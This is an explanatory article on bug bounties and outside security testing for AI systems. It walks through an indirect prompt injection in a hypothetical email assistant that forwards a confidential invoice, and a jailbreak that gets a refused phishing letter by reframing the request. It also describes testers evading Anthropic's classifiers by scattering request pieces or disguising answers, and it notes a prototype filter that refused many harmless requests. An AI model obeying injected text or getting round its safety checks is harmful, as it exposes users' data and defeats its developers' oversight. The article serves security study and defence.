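# Bug bounties for AI systems, and the case for and against human-led security testing

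## What a bug bounty is and what counts as a flaw in an AI system

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a system. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s, mostly for security flaws, which are mistakes that let someone read or change data, or block access to a system, without permission. The organisation publishes rules that include a scope, a list of the systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Someone who finds a flaw within the scope reports it privately, and if the organisation confirms the report, it pays them and fixes the flaw.

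AI companies have adopted bug bounties for their models and the software around them. Bounties work much as they always have for ordinary software failures, but they fit less well for failures that come from the model's own output or from the data and tools it can reach. A hypothetical email assistant illustrates the difference. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to instructions. The assistant reads a customer's inbox, answers questions about it, and drafts and sends messages.

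### The life of a report

A researcher with two test accounts notices that the assistant's server never checks who owns a mailbox before returning its messages. She confirms once that she can read one account's mail from the other, then stops.

The usual rules limit how far a researcher may exploit a flaw. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is a guide by CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and four partner agencies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The agencies advise companies to allow only as much exploitation as it takes to confirm a flaw, and to forbid acts such as copying or deleting data. In exchange, they recommend a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith and within the rules. Under the agencies' sample wording, the company treats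 the research as authorised, but if a third party sues the researcher, the company promises only to make that authorisation known.

She then writes the report. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other organisations, and its *Post-Submission Guide* asks for numbered steps that reproduce the problem, a proof of concept (a working demonstration) and an account of what an attacker could do with it. Analysts then triage the report, which means repeating her steps and checking whether it is real, new, in scope and serious. HackerOne estimates that this takes roughly two to four business days. The analysts then give the report a status. HackerOne's *Report States* defines "triaged" as valid and ready for repair, "informative" as true but requiring no action, and "duplicate" as reported earlier by someone else or already known to the company. Two reports can also count as duplicates when a single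 fix resolves both. Some customers also check the platform's validation themselves. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, for example, instructs the software company's own staff to review it before they accept a report.

GitLab's staff also rate severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It produces a score from 0 to 10 based on a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can work remotely, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much data leaks. The mailbox flaw would score high because any customer could read any other customer's mail without the victim doing anything. The payment depends largely on severity. HackerOne puts the time from submission to award at about two weeks, but it also says payment typically follows the fix, so the order seems to vary by programme.

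This flaw is simple to fix. Engineers add the missing ownership check, the researcher tests again, and the report's status changes to "resolved", which on HackerOne means that nobody can reproduce the flaw anymore. CISA and its partners also want developers to look for the same class of mistake elsewhere in the product.

The last step is disclosure. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* (July 2026 version), either side may ask to publish a closed report. By default, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days unless someone objects. Other programmes require the company's consent or rule out publication altogether. Private programmes impose secrecy by default, although CISA and its partners advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the long-running coordination centre CERT/CC, adds a deployment phase, in which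 whoever runs the software installs the fix. When an assistant runs on the company's own servers, the company installs the fix itself, and customers may never notice.

### Other ways to bring in outside testers

Several arrangements resemble a bounty, and people often use the names loosely. *Improving Vulnerability Identification, Management, and Remediation* (Vought, 2020), a White House memorandum to federal agencies, compares disclosure policies, bounties and penetration tests by who can see them, what they offer and how much they cover. The table adds two more arrangements that matter for AI.

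| Arrangement | Who tests | What the tester receives | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure programme without pay | Anyone | Typically recognition | Broad scope, no end date |
| Bug bounty | Anyone, or invited people if the programme is private | Money for each valid new flaw | Listed systems and kinds of flaw |
| Penetration test | A hired firm | A fee under contract | One specific target, in private |
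| Red teaming by invited experts | Specialists whom the developer chooses | Usually a fee or access | Often a model before its release |
| Prize competition | Anyone who enters | A prize for the best entries | One task, fixed dates |

A bounty hunter also bears the risk of finding nothing and going unpaid, whereas a penetration tester earns the fee either way. Vought ordered every agency to publish a disclosure policy within 180 days but only encouraged bounties, telling agencies to consider the cost and their own competence first.

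Red teaming has the least settled meaning of these terms. In its general sense, it means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, which bounty hunters also do. Expert red teaming differs in that the developer picks the people, often for their knowledge of a subject such as biology, and can give them access that it would not give the public.

### From Netscape to Twitter's cropping tool

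In October 1995 Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, offered rewards for bugs in the test version of Navigator 2.0. A spokeswoman told the Associated Press, in *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, that the idea was to "harness the intelligence of all the people out there on the Internet". This was an early commercial use of the idea Eric Raymond later called Linus's law: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". *Bugs Bounty*, by the pseudonymous Alice de 'nonymous (1995), quoted the rules at length to mock them. People who found severe bugs unrelated to security entered a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. A security bug could earn $1,000 if it was severe "as defined by Netscape", previously undiscovered, and reproducible by Netscape. HackerOne still pays only for flaws that are "reproducible and previously unknown".

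The Mozilla Foundation, which inherited Netscape's browser, announced its own bounty in 2004. It offered $500 for a critical security bug, with initial funding from a software company and an internet entrepreneur (Mozilla, *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities*, 2004). Large technology firms followed. Two companies that ran programmes for other organisations, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, appeared in 2012. HackerOne's founders included two Dutch hackers and Facebook's head of product security, and Bugcrowd started in Sydney. Both companies supplied a pool of testers with track records, staff for triage and a way to send money abroad, which a single firm would struggle to build alone.

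HackerOne hosted the US government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in the spring of 2016. According to the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016), 1,410 people signed up to test five public websites, and the first report arrived 13 minutes after the start. The department received 1,189 reports, of which 138, about one in nine, described valid and distinct flaws. The pilot cost $150,000, and roughly half of that went to the hackers. The US Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* adds that only about 250 participants reported anything and that earlier penetration tests had missed the flaws. It also gives the department's estimate that hiring a firm for a comparable audit would have cost more than $1 million. No such audit was run, so the saving is less certain than the count of flaws.

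Proposals to extend bounties to AI came soon after. In 2018 the legal scholar Amit Elazari Bar On argued in the essay *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms* that companies should reward reports of algorithmic harm as they do reports of security bugs. In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and many co-authors recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems.

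Twitter ran a bounty for algorithmic bias in 2021, after users noticed that its image-cropping algorithm tended to cut women and people of colour out of photographs. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) released the model and its code and gave entrants about a week to demonstrate further harms, which a panel of judges scored against a rubric. Despite its name, the challenge was a prize competition, and Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) put the prize money at $7,000. Entrants found that the algorithm also tended to crop out older people and people wearing turbans, yarmulkes or hijabs, according to Fortune's *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties* (2021). By then Twitter had switched the cropping tool off.

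The company kept the contest separate from its security bounty. A security team had no procedure for handling a finding that an algorithm favored some faces over others. The company warned that if anyone sent a bias report to the security bounty, it would close the report as "not applicable", a status that now lowers a HackerOne user's reputation by five points.

### Three kinds of flaw in one assistant

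The missing ownership check in the email assistant is a conventional flaw, meaning an ordinary software weakness in the code, servers or accounts around a model. It would be just as serious if the product contained no AI.

Now suppose that a stranger sends the customer an email containing instructions for the assistant, placed where a person is unlikely to notice them. When the customer asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's message with the rest, follows the instructions and forwards a confidential invoice to the stranger. This is an integration flaw, a weakness that arises where a model is connected to data, tools or permissions. The attack is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect because the text sits in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. The mail server delivered the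 mail, the model followed instructions in its input, and the sending tool sent the invoice, all roughly as their engineers intended. The combination caused the harm, because the model received the customer's request and the stranger's text together and had no dependable way to tell which had authority.

In a third case, the customer is the attacker. He asks the assistant for a letter that impersonates a bank to trick people into giving up their passwords. The assistant refuses, as its developer trained it to, but writes the letter when he reframes the request. This is a model-behaviour flaw, in which the model itself produces what its developer forbids, and the input that caused it is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. Model-behaviour flaws can also occur without an attacker. For example, the assistant might write curter replies to people with foreign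 names, against its developer's rules, which would resemble the flaws Twitter's entrants looked for.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) starts from the definition behind the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which requires harm to a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The stolen invoice meets this definition, but the fraudulent letter does not, because the assistant's own systems and data are intact. The paper therefore proposes the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, as set out in its documentation. This term covers bias and jailbreaks, but it also means that a developer that promises little in its documentation has few flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues note that the sparse documentation of one base model, which Mistral made for others to adapt,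 would hardly support the process they propose.

### Where the bounty model strains

Netscape required a bug to be reproducible, new and severe. These conditions suit the mailbox flaw, in which the server returns the wrong mail every time. All three are harder to apply to integration and model-behaviour flaws, which are also harder to repair.

A flaw in a language model can be hard to reproduce because the model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose the hidden instructions in the stranger's email work 15% of the time. An analyst who tries the attack five times has a 44% chance (0.85 to the fifth power) of seeing nothing, and may reject a true report. An analyst may also accept a report of a single bad output that is just one of the mistakes everyone expects a model to make. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter,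 where a report of one missed message is nearly useless but an easily repeated method for getting past the filter is worth having. A good report about an AI system therefore usually describes a method and how often it works.

The evidence can also disappear. Customers of a hosted model seldom know which version they are using, and after an update the reporter may be unable to show that the flaw existed. The company can then reject a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check, and a reporter can just as easily submit a handpicked sample. Cattell and colleagues propose that an independent panel settle such disputes and that an automated system re-run accepted examples against later versions. Re-running examples seems easier to adopt than the panel, which would require companies to give up the final say on what counts as a flaw in their own products.

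Rating the severity of a flaw in an AI system takes judgement. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) covers leaked data, but not how much a fraudulent letter helps a fraudster who could have written one unaided. The severity of a prompt injection depends on the product around the model. Injected instructions would achieve little against a chatbot that can only talk to the person who typed them in, but a good deal against an assistant that can send mail. Microsoft's bounty, as Cattell and colleagues described it in 2024, applied this distinction by excluding prompt injections unless they reached other users' privileged information.

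Novelty is even harder to judge. Suppose two people report jailbreaks for the fraudulent letter, one presented as fiction and the other as a staff training exercise. The company must decide whether these are one flaw or two. HackerOne's rule about a single fix gives a clear answer for the mailbox, where the second report is a duplicate if one new check closes both holes. For the jailbreaks, the company can't tell whether one round of retraining stops both until it has retrained the model, which may be months after it had to decide whom to pay. If it read the rule strictly, it would treat every jailbreak as a duplicate of the first because they all exploit the same imperfect training, but if it read the rule loosely, it would pay again for every rewording.

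Often, a flaw in an AI system can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. Cattell and colleagues list the usual remedies as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Twitter's remedy was to stop using the algorithm. The email company could train its assistant to refuse more firmly, but the assistant might then also refuse the bank employee who wants a sample scam for a staff course. Engineers have more options with integration flaws because they can change the software around the model, for instance by making the customer confirm any message to a new address. That limits the damage, though the model still follows the stranger's instructions. Disclosure is also harder, because flaws are usually published after they are repaired, and publishing a partly repaired flaw gives readers an attack that still works some of the time.

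### Attack success rate

If retraining cuts the injection's success rate from 15% to 1%, the system has improved, but the flaw is not "resolved" in HackerOne's sense. Developers and researchers describe such changes with an attack success rate, which can be measured per attempt or per scenario. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that work. The rate per scenario is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works. A scenario might combine a particular inbox with a particular attacker's goal.

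Say the email company builds 100 scenarios and runs ten attempts in each, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 5%. If all the successes fall in five scenarios where every attempt works, the share of scenarios with at least one success is also 5%, and the company has five scenarios to investigate. If each success falls in a different scenario, that share is 50%, and half of the scenarios are open to an attacker who can try ten times.

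The number of tries matters as much as the unit. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5%, that is 40% for ten attempts and over 99% for a hundred. The formula is a rough guide, because real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from failures, and some scenarios are harder than others. But an attacker who can send a hundred emails at no cost needs only one to work, so a 5% success rate per attempt leaves the customer with very little protection against that attacker.

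## What AI companies pay outside testers to find

OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in 2023, excluded the behaviour of its models. The programme paid up to $20,000 for security flaws, and people who found model-safety problems had to report them on a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted the company's explanation that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

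OpenAI and other large developers now pay outside testers to find some of these problems. Their public programmes mostly pay for reports of an AI product leaking data or doing something its user never authorised. They pay for jailbreaks mainly through private programmes, in which testers they have vetted try to get a model to answer a short list of forbidden questions.

### The public programmes

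OpenAI's security bounty still covers conventional flaws, and its rewards have grown quickly. The maximum rose from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported another increase in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for clear reports and repeat contributors can bring the total to $172,000. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws also more than quadrupled on average, which probably matters more because few people will ever collect the maximum.

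In March 2026 OpenAI added a public bounty for harms that need not involve a conventional security flaw. OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) lists agents first. An agent is a model that takes actions for its user, such as browsing the web or sending messages. The company pays testers who show that a stranger's text can take over someone's agent and make it leak data or do damage, as happened to the customer of the hypothetical email assistant. It also pays for outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and for ways around account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and OpenAI sets each amount at its discretion.

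An injection must also work at least half the time. This makes triage easy, because an analyst who tries such an attack five times has at most a 3% chance of seeing it fail every time. But the threshold excludes an injected email that works 15% of the time, even though ten such emails would probably succeed at least once. The programme's detailed rules seem softer than the announcement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a clause under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

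Google's program has nearly the same scope. According to the Forum post, it pays up to $20,000 for an AI flaw and prioritizes leaks of sensitive data and "rogue actions", such as those an injection can cause. Someone could also earn a reward by stealing a model's parameters, or by sending a calendar invitation that manipulates the recipient's assistant. Google pays nothing for jailbreaks or for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The point about sessions makes sense for a chatbot that swears at the person who provoked it, but not for one that explains how to make a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session.

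Microsoft has revised its AI rules more than any other company whose policies Piao and colleagues tracked over time, mainly to refine how it grades reports and sets payments for them. In 2024, it excluded most prompt injections. It publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. It accepts, for example, inputs that lead to a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", so Microsoft, like OpenAI, favours flaws that an analyst can reproduce.

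### Paying for jailbreaks

OpenAI's bounties for jailbreaks began as short campaigns about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) describes the September 2025 round, in which a tester had to find one prompt that got answers to ten biological and chemical questions in a fresh chat without setting off the company's moderation. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, and a team that needed several prompts could earn $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions in April 2026. The company's *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced in July that the campaign was becoming a continuing private programme and that the main reward was doubling to $50,000. Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

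Anthropic runs a similar programme, which pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that gets a model to answer a preset list of harmful biological questions, according to the Forum post. It too is open only to people with relevant experience, who apply or are invited and then sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Mozilla backs a different kind of programme, 0DIN, which buys flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* lists $500 for a single message that gets past a model's refusal, $2,500 for an attack that works on models from different providers, and up to $15,000 for severe cases such as running code on someone else's server. 0DIN buys jailbreaks that a developer would reject, because it turns validated reports into test prompts and detection tools and sells these to companies that use AI. A jailbreak that nobody can fully fix is still worth money to a customer that wants to know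 whether its own chatbot is vulnerable.

The table compares six of these programmes.

| Programme | Main targets | Jailbreaks | Who may take part | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Conventional flaws | No | Public | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | No | Public | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology | Preset biological questions | Universal only | Vetted applicants under a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
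| Anthropic model safety | Preset biological questions | Universal only | Vetted applicants under a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
| Google AI | Rogue actions, data leaks, model theft | No | Public | $20,000 |
| 0DIN | Flaws in many companies' models | Yes | Public | $15,000 |

### Anthropic's test of its classifiers

Anthropic began the best-documented bounty for model-behaviour flaws in August 2024. It gave testers early access to a safeguard the company had not yet deployed and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* mentions an earlier, invitation-only programme for safety problems in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's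 output.

The safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and had its model Claude generate many examples of each kind to train the classifiers on. The constitution allowed recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a version of Claude protected by a prototype of these classifiers. Nobody met the requirement for winning, which was to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak.

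However, the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. A filter that blocks too much is also harder to get past. Anthropic then built a cheaper version that refused less often and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of successful attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened this kind of system to the public for a week, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. On the third day it first offered prizes: $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part, holding more than 300,000 chats and spending about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but then four entrants did, including a team of two. Anthropic judged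 one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, because its finder had to feed the model parts of an answer. It paid the four entrants a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for the two who had won neither of the original ones.

The public demonstration was easier to beat than a deployed product in two respects. An automated grader told entrants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also didn't change the classifiers during the week, though in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its defences. But a real attacker may need only one answer. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question and four passing the eighth, so people can fail to find a universal jailbreak and still have many smaller successes. Anthropic also gives 339 as the total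 number of participants, which suggests that it left out anyone who never passed the first question.

In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated classifier system, and it later moved the participants to a bounty for its new model, Claude Opus 4 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports what testers found in this and later generations of the classifiers. It calls an attack "high-risk" if it answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column of the table counts attacks that reached this level of detail on all eight.

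| Classifier design | Test queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on the prompt and the answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one for suspicious chats | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

The four complete breaks of the older design took their finders 27 hours on average, by their own estimates, and the single break of its successor took 100 hours. The drop from 13 high-risk attacks to two partly reflects a smaller number of queries. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four such attacks, and the difference between four and two could easily be luck. The two-stage system was tested with more queries, but by then Anthropic had changed both the questions and the structure of the bounty.

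A footnote in the same paper matters more than these rates because it reports that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty found none, so it missed at least one. The final version adds a check on the model's internal activity, and no tester found a universal jailbreak for it in more than 1,700 hours. That is a good result, but it doesn't rule one out, because the bounty for the two-stage system also found none.

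Some testers attacked the older design by scattering pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, and others by making the model disguise its answer so that the output check couldn't recognise it. Anthropic responded by having one classifier read both sides of the conversation together. It could do this without retraining Claude, so a developer that can't correct a model directly may still be able to rebuild the filter around it. Two of the attacks also cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, so a jailbroken model may give worse help than its unguarded version. The gap between the two results suggests, however, that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

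### What other AI companies accept

Most AI companies have no published rules for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues searched bounty platforms, company websites and search engines for the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from lists by the market-research firm Gartner. They found 168 policies, some little more than a contact address. The other 96 companies had no public channel. Only 48 policies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text of those policies into 422 passages and classified each one. To check consistency, two of them separately classified the same 100 passages and mostly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

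The 48 policies were most likely to cover AI flaws that resemble familiar security failures. Unauthorised data access was in scope all nine times it was mentioned, and prompt injection was in scope ten times and out of scope four times. Harmful or insecure output was in scope ten times and out of scope twelve times. Jailbreaks were in scope three times and out of scope eight times, and hallucinations were in scope once and out of scope six times.

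The whole sample contains only 11 mentions of jailbreaks, so at least 253 of the 264 companies have published nothing on whether they want jailbreaks reported. Someone who finds one in these companies' products has to guess whether the company will welcome the report, ignore it or suspend their account.

The companies that exclude certain AI flaws gave reasons that match the difficulty of reproducing, grading and repairing them. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five said the results were hard to reproduce. Four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said they could not patch the problem. Price seems to be less of an obstacle. Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for conventional flaws, nine usually paid more and four paid less.

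These exclusions cover many of the AI failures that become public. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving the same companies and found that most of the incidents concerned harmful content. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because journalists, users and researchers supply the incidents in the database, and they can notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a data theft. The study ends in August 2025, before OpenAI's safety bounty, and it covers what companies promise, which may differ from what they pay for.

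### Who judges the developer

In the classifier bounty, Anthropic chose the questions and most of the testers, defined a universal jailbreak, and decided which entries met the definition. It also published the results, including the successful attacks on its own system, though no outsider could have forced it to.

Shayne Longpre of MIT and a large group of co-authors have argued since 2024 that developers should not be the only judges of their own products. To show that a model will break its developer's rules, a researcher usually has to break them too, and may lose her account or face a lawsuit. Their paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that AI developers offer these researchers a safe harbour. Their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope, and a shared way to reach every company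 that a flaw affects.

Some companies have adopted the first of these ideas. In the sample that Piao and colleagues studied, 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws include some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that don't. But a company can waive only its own legal claims, so it can't shield a tester from prosecution. Material showing child sexual abuse is the hardest case, because a tester who gets a model to produce it may be committing a crime whatever her purpose. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found guidance on this in only one.

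The same survey found that three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports and nine allow public disclosure. The reporting forms have between seven and 53 fields. Filling them in is especially hard work when one attack affects several companies' models, because the finder must write to each company separately and the recipients seldom pass reports on. After consulting 49 experts, nine of them from AI developers, Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send the same report to several developers, coordination centres and public incident databases. A developer that ignores such a report can no longer assume that nobody else has seen it, but it still decides whether to fix the flaw and whether to pay the finder.

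This case for outside testing depends on who the tester answers to, so it applies equally to people who work by hand and people who use automated attackers, which are programs that write, try and improve attacks without a person steering each step. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system relied partly on automated tools, and their finding was just as useful. An employee who tests by hand still answers to the company. Some testers are only partly independent. OpenAI's *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* (November 2026) announced that researchers from a security firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's own models to attack its defences. Cathedral may well notice things that OpenAI's staff would miss, but it is a partner using tools that OpenAI supplies, so it has less freedom than a researcher who can publish whatever she finds.

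Developers keep some programmes small and secret for practical and safety reasons. Anthropic said it limited the May 2025 round to invited testers so that it could give them timely feedback. Volume is a growing problem elsewhere too. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a surge in AI-written reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. In biology, a winning entry contains a working attack and perhaps also the answer that the safeguard was meant to block. Publishing either before the flaw is fixed could help the people the safeguard is meant to stop.

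This argument supports keeping attacks and answers secret. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of testers, the hours they spent and how many of them succeeded. Anthropic published all three for its public demonstration without giving away a usable method. The non-disclosure agreement in OpenAI's biology terms covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications, so a participant apparently could not publish even a count of successes.

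OpenAI seems to have become more open about ordinary security flaws. In 2023 it forbade researchers to disclose anything they had submitted, according to TechTarget. The survey by Longpre and colleagues now lists OpenAI's bounty among those that allow public disclosure, and in its policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities, the company promises to credit reporters by name if they wish.

### Whether safety bounties pay too little

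The Forum post criticises safety bounties for paying little and disclosing little about their decisions. Its most striking figures cover only OpenAI's public safety bounty, which had rewarded six flaws in total and paid an average of $250, the minimum reward, over the previous three months. The post says the programme began in July 2025, but OpenAI did not announce it publicly until March 2026.

Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives figures for both of OpenAI's public programmes from a few days after the announcement. The safety bounty had paid for two flaws, at an average of $500. The security bounty had paid for 417, and its average over the previous three months was $590.95, although its advertised maximum was then $100,000. Typical payments were thus small in both programmes. The November 2026 increase should have raised them for security flaws, but it did not apply to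 the safety bounty.

The numbers may be low because OpenAI's agents are hard to hijack, which the post's author thinks is the most likely explanation. It's also possible that few people have looked, or that OpenAI rejects reports that deserve payment. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it has accepted and rejected, or why. A count of all submissions, like the one the Department of Defense gave for Hack the Pentagon, would help.

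The complaint about pay fits the private programmes less well, though developers pay the advertised rewards only if someone succeeds. The post lists OpenAI's biology reward as $25,000, half the current amount. Anthropic's public demonstration paid $55,000 for an estimated 3,700 hours of work, an average of about $15 an hour, but four of the 339 entrants received all of it.

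## The case for large crowds

Only four of the 339 people in Anthropic's public demonstration passed every level. If a company can't tell in advance who will succeed, it does better to open the bounty to a large and varied crowd than to pick a few testers itself. This argument and nearly all the evidence for and against it come from ordinary software.

### The two claims in Linus's law

The programmer Eric Raymond formulated Linus's law in the late 1990s to explain the success of Linux, an operating system that several thousand volunteers had built over the internet. He named it after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and sometimes released more than one version a day so that users could test it. The short form of the law is "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond gave the longer form in *Release Early, Release Often*, where he wrote that with enough testers and fellow developers,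 "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

That sentence contains two claims: someone will notice and describe the problem, and someone will see how to fix it. Raymond at first treated them as one. Torvalds corrected him, saying that the person who finds a problem usually isn't the person who understands it, and that finding it is "the bigger challenge".

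A bounty depends mainly on the law's claim about noticing. Linux volunteers could read the code and send in a repair, but an outsider who tests a company's website usually can't do either. Both claims hold for the missing ownership check in the email assistant, because one researcher notices the flaw and any competent engineer can see the fix. But a crowd might notice hundreds of jailbreaks without the fix being obvious to anyone. For AI models, evidence that crowds find bugs therefore supports only the claim about noticing, and it doesn't show whether the models' flaws ever run out.

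In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the essay that contains the chapter, Raymond gave several reasons for his optimism. Testers can work in parallel with little coordination. Ten people writing a program together form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and 100 people form 4,950. Testers only need to talk to the developer who collects their reports, so 100 testers need 100 lines of communication. Volunteers also select themselves, since anyone who sends in a sensible fix has already used the software and learned how it works.

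His main reason was that people differ. Adding testers raises the chance that one of them has the knowledge that makes a difficult bug easy to find. If each tester has an independent 1% chance of noticing a bug, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 63% with 100 testers and over 99% with 500. The calculation fails if the testers all learned the same techniques and overlook the same things. That is also the main doubt about replacing a crowd with many copies of one AI model.

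Raymond's evidence was thin. He argued that if the law were false, undiscovered bugs should have made a system as complex as Linux, with so many people changing it, collapse. But a system can run well for years with a serious security flaw, which may do no harm until someone exploits it. He also reported that Linux testers almost never wasted effort finding the same bug twice, whereas bounties need rules for duplicate reports.

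### Why a new tester finds what others missed

In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) gave a mathematical reason to want varied testers. They wanted to explain why large programs become reliable so slowly, even when developers fix every bug that testing reveals.

If a share *E* of all possible inputs triggers a bug, the chance that *t* random tests all miss it is e^(−*Et*). A bug triggered by one input in 100 has a 37% chance of going undetected after 100 tests and almost no chance after 1,000. A bug triggered by one input in a million will very probably go undetected in both cases.

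The bugs in a large program range from common to very rare. Testing removes the common ones first, so each remaining bug takes longer to find. Brady and colleagues showed that after *t* tests, the chance that the program fails the next one is roughly *c*/*t*, where *c* is a constant that depends on the program. The formula applies once the tests outnumber the program's original bugs.

The decline in the failure rate is easiest to derive if bugs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of rarity, with as many between one in 100 and one in 1,000 as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The density of bugs with failure rate ε is then *c*/ε, where *c* is a constant. Each bug adds ε to the total failure rate until it is found, and the chance that it survives *t* tests is about e^(−ε*t*). The total is therefore the integral of ε × (*c*/ε) × e^(−ε*t*) over all ε, which equals *c*/*t*. Edward Adams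 had already measured a decline of this kind in IBM's mainframe operating systems, and his data on commercial software show roughly this spread.

Under the formula, testers must double their total testing so far to halve the failure rate. A program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing. Each doubling also removes about the same number of bugs as the one before, so finding that many more bugs takes twice as much testing each time.

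Testers don't choose inputs at random, however. They concentrate on the uses they expect and the areas they know. If a tester runs 1,000 tests on one tenth of a program, she makes that tenth as free of bugs as 10,000 tests spread over the whole program would, but she doesn't improve the other nine tenths. Her falling failure rate is therefore almost no evidence of how the program will behave for someone who uses it differently. Brady and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, a team soon reaches diminishing returns, and then another tester takes over and quickly finds important bugs.

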